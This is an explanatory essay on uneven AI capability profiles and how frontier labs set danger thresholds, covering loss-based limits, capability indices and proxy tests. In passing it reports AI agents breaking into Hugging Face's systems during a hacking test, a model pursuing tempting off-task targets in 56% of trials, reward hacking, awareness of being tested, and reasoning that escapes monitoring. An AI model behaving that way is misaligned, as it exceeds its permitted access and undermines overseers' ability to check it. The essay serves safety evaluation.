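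A model can score 65% without finishing a single task, because finishing a task means meeting all of its requirements. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently. It will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% per requirement, it would meet all ten about 14% of the time, and at 96%, about two-thirds of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why a model can improve for a long time before it finishes any work to standard, and then quite suddenly start finishing a lot of it. Epoch's 65% is the share of requirements met and FrontierMath's 98% is the share of problems solved, so the difference between them isn't a measure of jaggedness.

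The leading models also differ from each other. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts Astra at 170 on Epoch's mathematics index and 164 on its software index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Each index has its own scale, so these scores don't show that Astra was better at mathematics than at software. They do show that it trailed Fable on software, and Astra's relative weakness there seems to have persisted. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including biology, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering.

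### Why the profile has this shape

The most common explanation for models' uneven abilities is that some work is much easier to check than other work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so training can use millions of accurate rewards. Toner's 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* contrasts this with business strategy, where the result may not be clear for years, and with arranging a child's summer camps, which isn't intellectually hard but has no obvious score. METR adds that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score. If so, models will tend to look better on benchmarks than on the real work the benchmarks are meant to represent.

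Epoch's results fit this explanation, since the models did best on well-defined tasks. The earlier photograph questions fit it less well. Reviewers agreed on the answer to each one, so a developer could reward a model for getting it right, but the best model still got only about half right. Being able to check answers probably makes fast progress possible but doesn't guarantee it, since someone also has to collect the tasks and pay for the training.

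The choice of training data is a second cause of unevenness. Kan and colleagues deliberately left government and real estate out of their benchmark and focused on fields where they think the best models will matter most. If developers spend their money the same way, a model's strengths will follow demand. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on specific goals may make models more jagged and that different pretraining data may make them less so, but they haven't tested either idea. A developer could test both by measuring a model's profile at each stage of training.

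Toner's other main explanation is that models lack the context for some tasks. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model, but it is harder to give a model everything a grant manager knows. One of Toner's colleagues, who manages grants at Georgetown University, works through several awkward websites with partly outdated guidance and has to know whom to phone when something doesn't work. Most tests don't reveal this problem because they give people as little context as the models. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers and expects someone who already knew the project to be faster.

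Missing context doesn't fully explain the gap, because a model can have the relevant material and still not use it well. Epoch supplied many examples for the graphic, and the chart was still cluttered. Mollick found that Fable 5.2 explained why the rhythm of certain poems mattered without considering what Auden had said about them, even though it had already read Auden's published criticism for the same project. The causes probably overlap, because judging which material matters is also hard to reward.

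Toner also mentions physical work and opponents who try to make a system fail as sources of unevenness. Both could matter for dangerous tasks, which may involve a laboratory or a defended network.

### Whether the unevenness will last

Many people expect these gaps to disappear, some because they think AI will soon automate AI research and then fix its remaining weaknesses. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, but they accept that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome its weaknesses. Individual gaps can close quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Computer use, which lagged in METR's 2025 comparison, has also improved, and OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0.

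Toner replies that new gaps can remain while old ones close, because the causes are still there. Toner compares the process to hot and cold fluids mixing, which will end up at one temperature but form swirls and hot spots for a long time first. AI could eventually beat people at everything and still progress very unevenly until then. For safety thresholds, this unevenness matters more than the eventual outcome, since a developer has to decide about one model on one date.

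The trend data don't settle the dispute, partly because the answer depends on the scale. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, and both double every four months. After two years the horizons are 6,400 and 128 minutes. The ratio is still 50 to 1, but the gap has grown from 98 minutes to 6,272. On tests made up of one-hour tasks, however, METR's typical curve would give scores of 61% and 5% at the start and 98% and 66% at the end, so the gap would shrink from 56 points to 32. METR did find one domain where the ratio was getting worse. Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double the distance it could cover between failures, compared with a typical doubling time of about four months in software.

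A more radical view is that unevenness is only an artefact of comparing models with people. Morris and colleagues concede part of this by calling jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric". By definition, a model counts as smooth if it has the usual human pattern of strengths, and people would count as jagged if models were the standard instead.

The size of any jaggedness score depends on this choice, but the unevenness is real. The ranking of Astra and Fable reverses between mathematics and software whether or not any person takes the tests, and GPT-5 solved some two-hour tasks every time and others never. The human comparison is also useful because it shows safety testers where the ordering assumption is likely to mislead them.

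The human baseline becomes less helpful as models surpass people. If a future model scored 4 standard deviations above the human average at judging photographs and 40 above it at planning biology experiments, clipping would reduce both scores to 3. If the model also scored at least 3 on everything else on the list, its jaggedness index would be zero.

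## Triggers based on overall capability

A full profile takes many tests, so someone has to decide which models should get them. Many rules base this decision on a general trigger, like the average score the invented developer used to decide whether to test Models A and B for skill at biology. Real rules use training compute, benchmark scores or the trend of a capability index. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed adding pretraining loss.

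### Compute, benchmarks and trends

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of *tokens*, the word fragments that make up the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶. These thresholds are meant to cover any model large enough to have new abilities, whatever those turn out to be.

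Compute appeals to lawmakers as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, without running any tests, and the figure leaves little to dispute afterwards. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when progress came mainly from scale, regulators could see who was scaling up by tracking scarce chips and energy, and could roughly predict the next model's capabilities.

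That link has weakened. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. These models include some that were the most capable of their time. Anthropic has wanted the legal threshold lowered to 10²⁵ since June. A lower threshold would cover more models, but better training methods would presumably make it less effective too.

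*Effective compute* is meant to allow for this by counting better methods as extra operations. If a developer doubles the operations and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies some way behind the leaders, requires full testing for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute reaches four times that of the last fully tested model. It also requires full testing at least every six months, because later training can improve a model.

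The same template has a *general capability threshold*, below which a company can skip the full tests. The model must score below a set level on each of several cheap benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, which is stricter than requiring a low average. Two further conditions guard against a model that is weak overall but strong in a dangerous area. The model must also score low on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and the company must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

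A break in the trend of a capability index can also be a trigger. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index rose by 6 points a year among models that don't reason before answering, and has risen by 14 a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. According to the online note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in the safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. A break in the trend might reveal that AI has started to speed up AI research, which no test of a single model would show.

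The speedup might also have a more ordinary cause. In a 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, and progress in Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the second speedup may only reflect Anthropic's later start on large-scale reinforcement learning. Either way, the change is a good enough reason to test, but it is much weaker evidence that AI is automating research.

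### Pachocki's proposal

*Pretraining loss* is how badly a model predicts held-out text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with a model that has read "I really like" and has to predict "chocolate". If it gave that word a probability *p*, its loss on the word is −ln *p*. The loss that OpenAI reports, which it calls log-perplexity, is the average over a large set of tokens:

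loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically assigned a probability of about 40% (e^(−0.904)) to the actual next token. For GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761, the typical probability was about 47%.

Pachocki (2026) published these figures for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands. The post argues that most methods for building AI use intelligence that comes from learning to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a great deal of data. If so, loss should track general ability. Loss also hits a ceiling less easily than benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may itself be risky.

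*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, where the typical probability is about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

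Pachocki names four problems with the idea, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- A loss figure is detached from any test result that a developer can act on.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows its floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss, and a small drop near the floor might matter more than a large one far above it.

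The first problem is less serious than it looks. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 90 on a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, so the second model appears to have reached Pachocki's window although it predicts the passage no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data.

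### METR's reading of the curve

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses of the 13 models for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times. At the new pace, OpenAI's unreleased November model, with a loss of 0.732, was between two and a half and four months from Pachocki's window.

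A loss trigger is as hard to use on the flat part of the curve as on the steep part. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Reasoning models arrived in that period, so a loss trigger would not have fired during one of the largest changes in what models could do.

In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index sped up to match. Before February, the top score on Epoch's index typically rose about 14 points in a year in which OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022, or roughly six points for each 0.01 of loss. If the index has kept rising at the same pace, a 0.01 drop in loss now corresponds to about one point. A developer who had set a limit on loss using the earlier rate would have badly overestimated how many points each further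 drop would add.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, METR researchers offered a hypothesis on December 5 to explain the gap between OpenAI models' perplexity and their measured capabilities. Models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning before an answer. Progress on that skill would raise index scores without changing the loss, and OpenAI's models seem to have varied in how much they relied on this skill versus lower loss.

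The cause of the break is also uncertain. A post in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes it to OpenAI catching up. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in about March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's curve gives this some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change was less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

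The philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement problem, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code and recent models train on more code. Ivanov checked this on 19 open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Losses on code, web text and miscellaneous text correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models or its small data set.

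### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks of using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's own models show how much that leaves out. 机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's charts:

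| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese account of the post, notes that as loss fell, the rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the stronger model. A limit of 0.89, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

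These scores come from a private index that Anthropic built from Epoch's method, adding many internal benchmarks. The online note *Epoch AI* explains that this makes them not directly comparable with the public scores. But the gains don't seem to result from Anthropic's choices, because Epoch AI's public index also shows a gain, from 142.67 for o1 to 147.06 for o3, with 90% confidence intervals that don't overlap.

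Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make loss look worse with almost no downside. It could change how it ends pretraining, or train partly for a goal other than predicting the next token, and still have an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so sales wouldn't suffer. Lowering an index score would be harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Because −ln 0 is infinite, its loss would be infinite too, however capable it was. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

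Loss can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower loss is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. The first gives the right answer a probability of 90% on nine questions and 0.1% on the tenth. The second gives it 60% on six questions and 48% on four. The first model gets nine right and the second six, yet the first has the higher loss (0.79 versus 0.60), because its one confident mistake accounts for most of its loss.

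The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to train smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this is more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents.

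Kaplan's figures support this objection only weakly. Four Claude models that went through later training at the same time got misalignment scores of 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better. The models with larger and stronger pretraining did best, but the comparison is about the strength of pretraining, not the amount of reinforcement learning. Kaplan also concedes that Fable 5.2, which got the best score, showed the most awareness of being tested.

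However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. OpenAI's finding is also the best argument for Pachocki's version of a limit. If the worry is that developers will lose the ability to follow what a model is thinking, loss may be a more relevant measure than a score on finished work.

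### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, conclude that a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. Besides gaming, their biggest worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If a company then broke the limit, or a rival stole the methods, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They would favor a limit much more strongly if it also slowed research on pretraining methods. They also think current pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

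They still support the limit, because even a temporary delay would give more time and companies could add further limits once a first standard existed. But Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, calls limits on what models can do a fundamentally bad way to slow down, and would rather cap compute or delay the use of new models.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He predicted the Epoch index for the 19 public models, all of them reasoning models, from the underlying pretrained model's loss and the release date. With loss held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best public models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that annual gain would have continued if loss had been frozen. Ivanov concluded that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

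The pace might fall by less than half, since companies that couldn't improve pretraining would presumably spend more on everything else. The leading companies' private models may also behave differently. Halving the pace would still be a large effect for a single rule, but a company would be wrong to treat the limit as proof that its models had stopped improving.

### Knowing that something has changed but not what

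A fairly simple remedy for Kaplan's first objection is to measure models after all their training. An index does this, and Kaplan wants developers to track one alongside loss and other measures. But developers can calculate an index score only once a model is nearly finished, while they know its compute before training and its loss at the end of pretraining. The score also depends on who runs the tests and how. Kaplan's comparison, for example, tested Claude models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one.

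A second problem is that even a perfect measure of overall ability wouldn't show whether a new model could now help with a biological weapon, break into a power company's network or run AI experiments by itself. Pachocki's window is a clear case, since the expected abilities are unknown and, according to the post, "we may not be testing for them today". Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

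Different dangers call for different safeguards. In METR's template, a model that can help with chemical or biological weapons can't be released publicly until it has refusals or filters strong enough to stop malicious users. A model that can automate AI research needs protection against theft by leading state hackers, and the company must publish a plan for keeping its safety methods up to date before using the model, even internally. A company can't tell from a five-point rise on an index of overall capability which of these safeguards a model needs.

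Pachocki's limit has less of this problem than most triggers. It ties the halt to a general inability to understand and monitor models, so developers wouldn't need to know which dangerous ability comes next. The overall capability score can serve as the trigger if it tracks how hard models are to monitor, and OpenAI's finding about unwritten reasoning suggests that it does to some extent.

### When to test and when to skip a test

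As with the invented Models A and B, overall measures are most useful for deciding when to test, because a false alarm does little harm. A developer can therefore use several triggers, and OpenAI's releases show why one may not be enough. A company that tested GPT-4o at its release in May 2024 and followed METR's six-month rule would have tested again in November and the following May. OpenAI released o1 in December and o3 in April, so both could have come out between tests. The fourfold rule would not have helped if the company had estimated effective compute from loss, which hardly changed. A rule to retest after every five-point rise on an index would have prompted tests of both models.

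The same numbers are a much less reliable reason to skip a test. METR's template sometimes allows a company to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its general capability with that of a model already tested. That argument relies on the single-scale assumption. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, even though Kan and colleagues found a software engineering weakness in Astra. If tests had shown that Astra was too weak at programming to automate AI research, its tie with Fable would not have justified leaving Fable untested.

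The template's exemption for models far behind the leaders is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on general ability alone. The inexpensive tests for weapons and hacking skills might detect a dangerous strength that general benchmarks miss, and the condition about biological data rules out one obvious way to create such a strength. Without those two conditions, a company could train a small model on laboratory protocols and release it without testing its knowledge of biology, because it did poorly at school mathematics.

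## Thresholds for a single domain and what a failed test proves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide separately for each dangerous domain how much skill is too much, so they don't have to assume that a model that is bad at biology will also be bad at hacking. But they make a similar assumption within each domain when they rank levels of danger and when they draw conclusions from a failed test.

### The thresholds in force in late 2026

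Companies revise these policies often. METR's December 2025 comparison covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's, and both companies have since replaced them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, from April 17.

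OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI still used version 2's wording to assess GPT-6 Astra in September. The table paraphrases the thresholds in these three documents.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
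| Biological and chemical weapons | *Non-novel:* gives significant help to people with a basic technical background. *Novel:* can stand in for the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. | *High:* gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. *Critical:* enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help. | *Tracked:* helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. *Critical:* helps them enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
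| Cyberattack | None | *High:* automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. | *Critical:* helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
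| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. | *High:* as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical:* outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. | *Acceleration:* has sped up AI progress substantially compared with the past. *Automation:* can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. |

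The companies use different baselines to measure how much a model helps with weapons. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for novel weapons, is the best AI models of 2023. These baselines are fixed, so a model can reach a threshold even if a competitor's model already offers the same help.

Each list also has gaps. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, nuclear or radiological weapons, or manipulating people. It does have one for misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a research topic without a threshold, and in 2025 it dropped persuasion because the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with the law, covers harmful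 manipulation and loss of control.

Google's list is the longest. It includes an exploratory level for manipulation and a lower, "tracked" level for models that can get around basic oversight. But it has one critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and no higher level for novel weapons.

A missing threshold matters most when a model is unusually capable in the domain it would have covered. In September, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattack. An Anthropic model with the same skill would not have crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds through hacking alone. Anthropic could still have responded, since it says its policy is only one part of its approach to safety, but the policy would not have specified when to do so.

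### Where a single scale comes back

OpenAI's two levels look like successive steps, and the first version of its framework had four. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* defends Low and Medium, the two levels OpenAI dropped, because they let a reader place a model's danger on a scale from 0 to 4.

The levels on a scale like that describe different kinds of help. In biology, a model reaches High by helping novices create known threats, and one way to reach Critical is by helping experts create new ones. A model might offer ideas that only an expert could use and still be very bad at teaching a beginner basic technique, which would make it Critical without being High. OpenAI's rules could cover such a model because they attach safeguards to each level separately. But a tester who sees it fail the tests for High might skip the tests for Critical.

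The companies also use tests in one subject to judge risk in another. OpenAI uses biology tests as the indicators for its whole biological and chemical category because biological threats are potentially more severe. This is a good reason to test biology first, but it isn't evidence that a model weak at biology is also weak at chemistry.

Anthropic does something similar on a larger scale. Its threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now it evaluates only AI research. It expects this to be enough because AI research probably suits current models better than the other fields do, and because automating it could quickly lead to all the other threats. Both reasons are plausible given how good models are at software. But another field could still be automated first if, for example, a developer trained a model mainly on chemistry and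 connected it to an automated laboratory.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends partly on a measure of overall ability, because one way to cross it is for "AI aggregate capabilities" to improve twice as fast as before. Anthropic defines this as two years' progress in one year. If computing power and training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 9 × 9, or 81-fold. A capability index that normally rises 14 points a year would rise 28.

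### From a failed test to "below the threshold"

For most of these thresholds, the companies rely on proxy tests. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets their pass marks in advance, calling these marks "indicative thresholds". If a model stays below them, OpenAI's internal safety group may conclude that it has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. Google likewise treats a model as safe enough to develop and release if its assessment finds the model has reached none of the levels. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's framework for containing almost nothing about the tests, so readers have to look for them in the safety reports on individual models.

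Written out in full, the argument from a failed test is:

1. The model failed the proxy test.
2. The test brought out the best that the model can do.
3. Any model that can do the dangerous task can also pass the proxy test. *(This is the ordering assumption.)*
4. A model that can't do the dangerous task is below the threshold.
5. Therefore, this model is below the threshold.

The logic is valid, so the conclusion is in doubt only if a premise is. Poor elicitation would undermine the claim that the test showed the model's full ability. The link between task and threshold fails if the threshold has two alternative conditions and the company rules out only one. It also fails if the company has overlooked a way to cause the harm. Google, for instance, derives its critical levels from the main *foreseeable* paths to severe harm.

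Uneven profiles cast doubt on one premise, the ordering assumption. It usually holds for people, which is why it seems natural. For example, a cook who can't follow a recipe probably can't run a restaurant kitchen, and we know this from long experience of how cooks learn. We have much less experience of which abilities occur together in AI models, and new training methods can change this.

The assumption doesn't have to be perfect for a failed test to be useful. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can do the dangerous task, and that 80% of models that can't do it fail the proxy. If 10% of the models that *can* do it also fail the proxy, the chance that a model which fails is nevertheless dangerous is:

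(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 3%

If 40% of capable models fail the proxy, the chance that a model that failed is capable anyway is about 11%. That chance is zero only if no capable model ever fails. A company could reasonably accept a 3% risk in many settings, but OpenAI reserves these thresholds for harms such as thousands of deaths, so even 3% may be too high. In practice nobody knows whether 10% or 40% of capable models fail, because testers have hardly any models they know can do the dangerous task.

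### Guttman scales

Social scientists have a name for a set of tests that satisfies the ordering assumption. In a *Guttman scale*, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman, anyone who passes one item also passes every easier item. Here are four invented models on four tasks from a harmless laboratory project, such as growing yeast:

| Task, easiest first | Model C | Model D | Model E | Model F |
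| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer textbook questions | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Spot errors in a written procedure | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Explain why an experiment failed | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Plan the whole project | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

If tasks form a scale, so that a model that passes one task also passes every easier one, the number of passes determines which tasks the model can do. A model with two passes must have passed the two easiest. This is a demanding condition, since four tasks allow 16 patterns of passes and fails and only five fit the scale. With ten tasks, only 11 of 1,024 fit.

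If all models followed this pattern, spotting errors would be a perfect proxy for ruling out the ability to plan the project. Now compare Model D with a more uneven one:

| Task | Model D | Model G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer textbook questions | Pass | Pass |
| Spot errors in a written procedure | Pass | Fail |
| Explain why an experiment failed | Fail | Fail |
| Plan the whole project | Fail | Pass |
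| **Passes** | **2** | **2** |

Model G has the same total as Model D, but it can do the hardest task and fails the proxy. A tester would clear G for the same reason as Model C, but clearing G would be a mistake. G might have trained on thousands of good project plans and almost no faulty procedures, much as the 15-puzzle model trained on almost no easy boards.

A standard check, the *coefficient of reproducibility*, could easily miss the problem. It is the share of results that match the pattern predicted from each model's total. G's results differ from its predicted pattern in two places, so the coefficient for all five models is 18/20, or 90%. By a common rule of thumb, 90% is enough to accept a scale. With fifty models, and G still the only exception, the coefficient would be 99%.

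Even if a single number did describe every model's ability, tests might not have a fixed order of difficulty. In the formula behind Epoch AI's index, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty parameter but different slopes. A model with an index of 130 should score about 4% on ARC-AGI and 23% on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI looks harder. At an index of 150, the predicted scores are 72% and 59%, so WeirdML looks harder. A tester who ranked the two tests using weak models would have the order backwards for strong ones.

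### Failing the proxy and passing it

Model G shows the more dangerous error, in which a model fails the proxy but can do the real task another way. Something close to this happened in cybersecurity in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. A tester who counted only solved exercises could have given a low score to an agent that had helped compromise a real company.

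OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up test built from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with tempting targets placed in the surrounding simulated systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The test measured willingness to cheat rather than skill, but it shows how often a model may ignore the route the tester intended.

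In biology, OpenAI tests both how useful a model's information would be to a person making a weapon and how well the model can use tools itself, for example to order materials online. A test of advice alone would clear a model that gave beginners confusing advice but operated equipment well.

Passing the proxy doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, because the model may still lack a skill that the real task needs. In ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, a model must write working attacks for flaws that are already public. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or to invent and carry out new kinds of attack. A model could be excellent at using flaws without being any good at finding them. Whether a missing skill makes a model harmless also depends on what else it can do and who is using it.

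Treating a pass as proof is usually the safer mistake, but it has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and it expected the safeguards to hinder legitimate security work at first. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. These burdens were justified for Astra, which did have the dangerous skills, but a company that took them on after every false alarm would soon want to raise its pass marks.

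A low pass mark gives some protection against clearing a dangerous model. Google sets "alert thresholds" that a model is meant to hit before it reaches a critical level, so that Google has time to respond. This works if a model's proxy score rises steadily as the model approaches the dangerous skill. It doesn't help with a model like G, which can score near zero on the proxy and still do the real task.

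### Proxies that every model passes

A proxy test can rule out a dangerous capability only if the model fails it, so a proxy that every leading model passes can't rule out the capability in any of them. A pass isn't evidence of danger either if models pass whether or not they can do the real task. In the earlier calculation, the tester's estimate would stay at 20%.

Several proxies have reached this point or are close to it. The best models already score well above experts on the weapons-related questions in WMDP, so a current model is unlikely to score low enough to reassure anyone. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it might also have seen the published software flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, a widely used engine that runs JavaScript on web pages. These flaws had become public only between June and August 2026.

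In this new test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attack. OpenAI then had experts assess the model against a well-defended browser and operating system, and Astra broke into both. By then the model was doing what the threshold describes, so OpenAI was no longer really using a proxy.

As models pass the safe tests, the tests on which their scores still differ tend to look more and more like the dangerous task. In cybersecurity, a company can run these tests on isolated computers and then report any flaws the models find. There is no acceptable equivalent for releasing a pathogen, so it is a more serious problem in biology when models max out the safe proxy tests.

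Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research at the time, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. To avoid relying on those judgments alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model and promised one for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

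OpenAI made a similar choice in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI held back parts of the work on Astra for several weeks before it had confirmed that Astra was at that level. Both companies treated the lack of a convincing test failure as a reason to act, which seems right when no useful proxies remain.

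A company can also respond by raising the threshold. Google allows itself to change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That makes sense for a proxy that turned out to be too easy. But if the company did this every time a model reached the threshold, the early warning would come later each time and might eventually not come.

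### Batteries of tests and expert judgment

Defenders of current practice can reply that no company relies on one proxy. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. OpenAI can also commission "deep dives", such as attacks on the model by human experts or laboratory studies, and it bases its final decision on all the evidence. Google uses outside experts and monitors what happens after a model's release. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, partly because they might miss new risks. It now favours a reasoned argument based on the best evidence available at the time.

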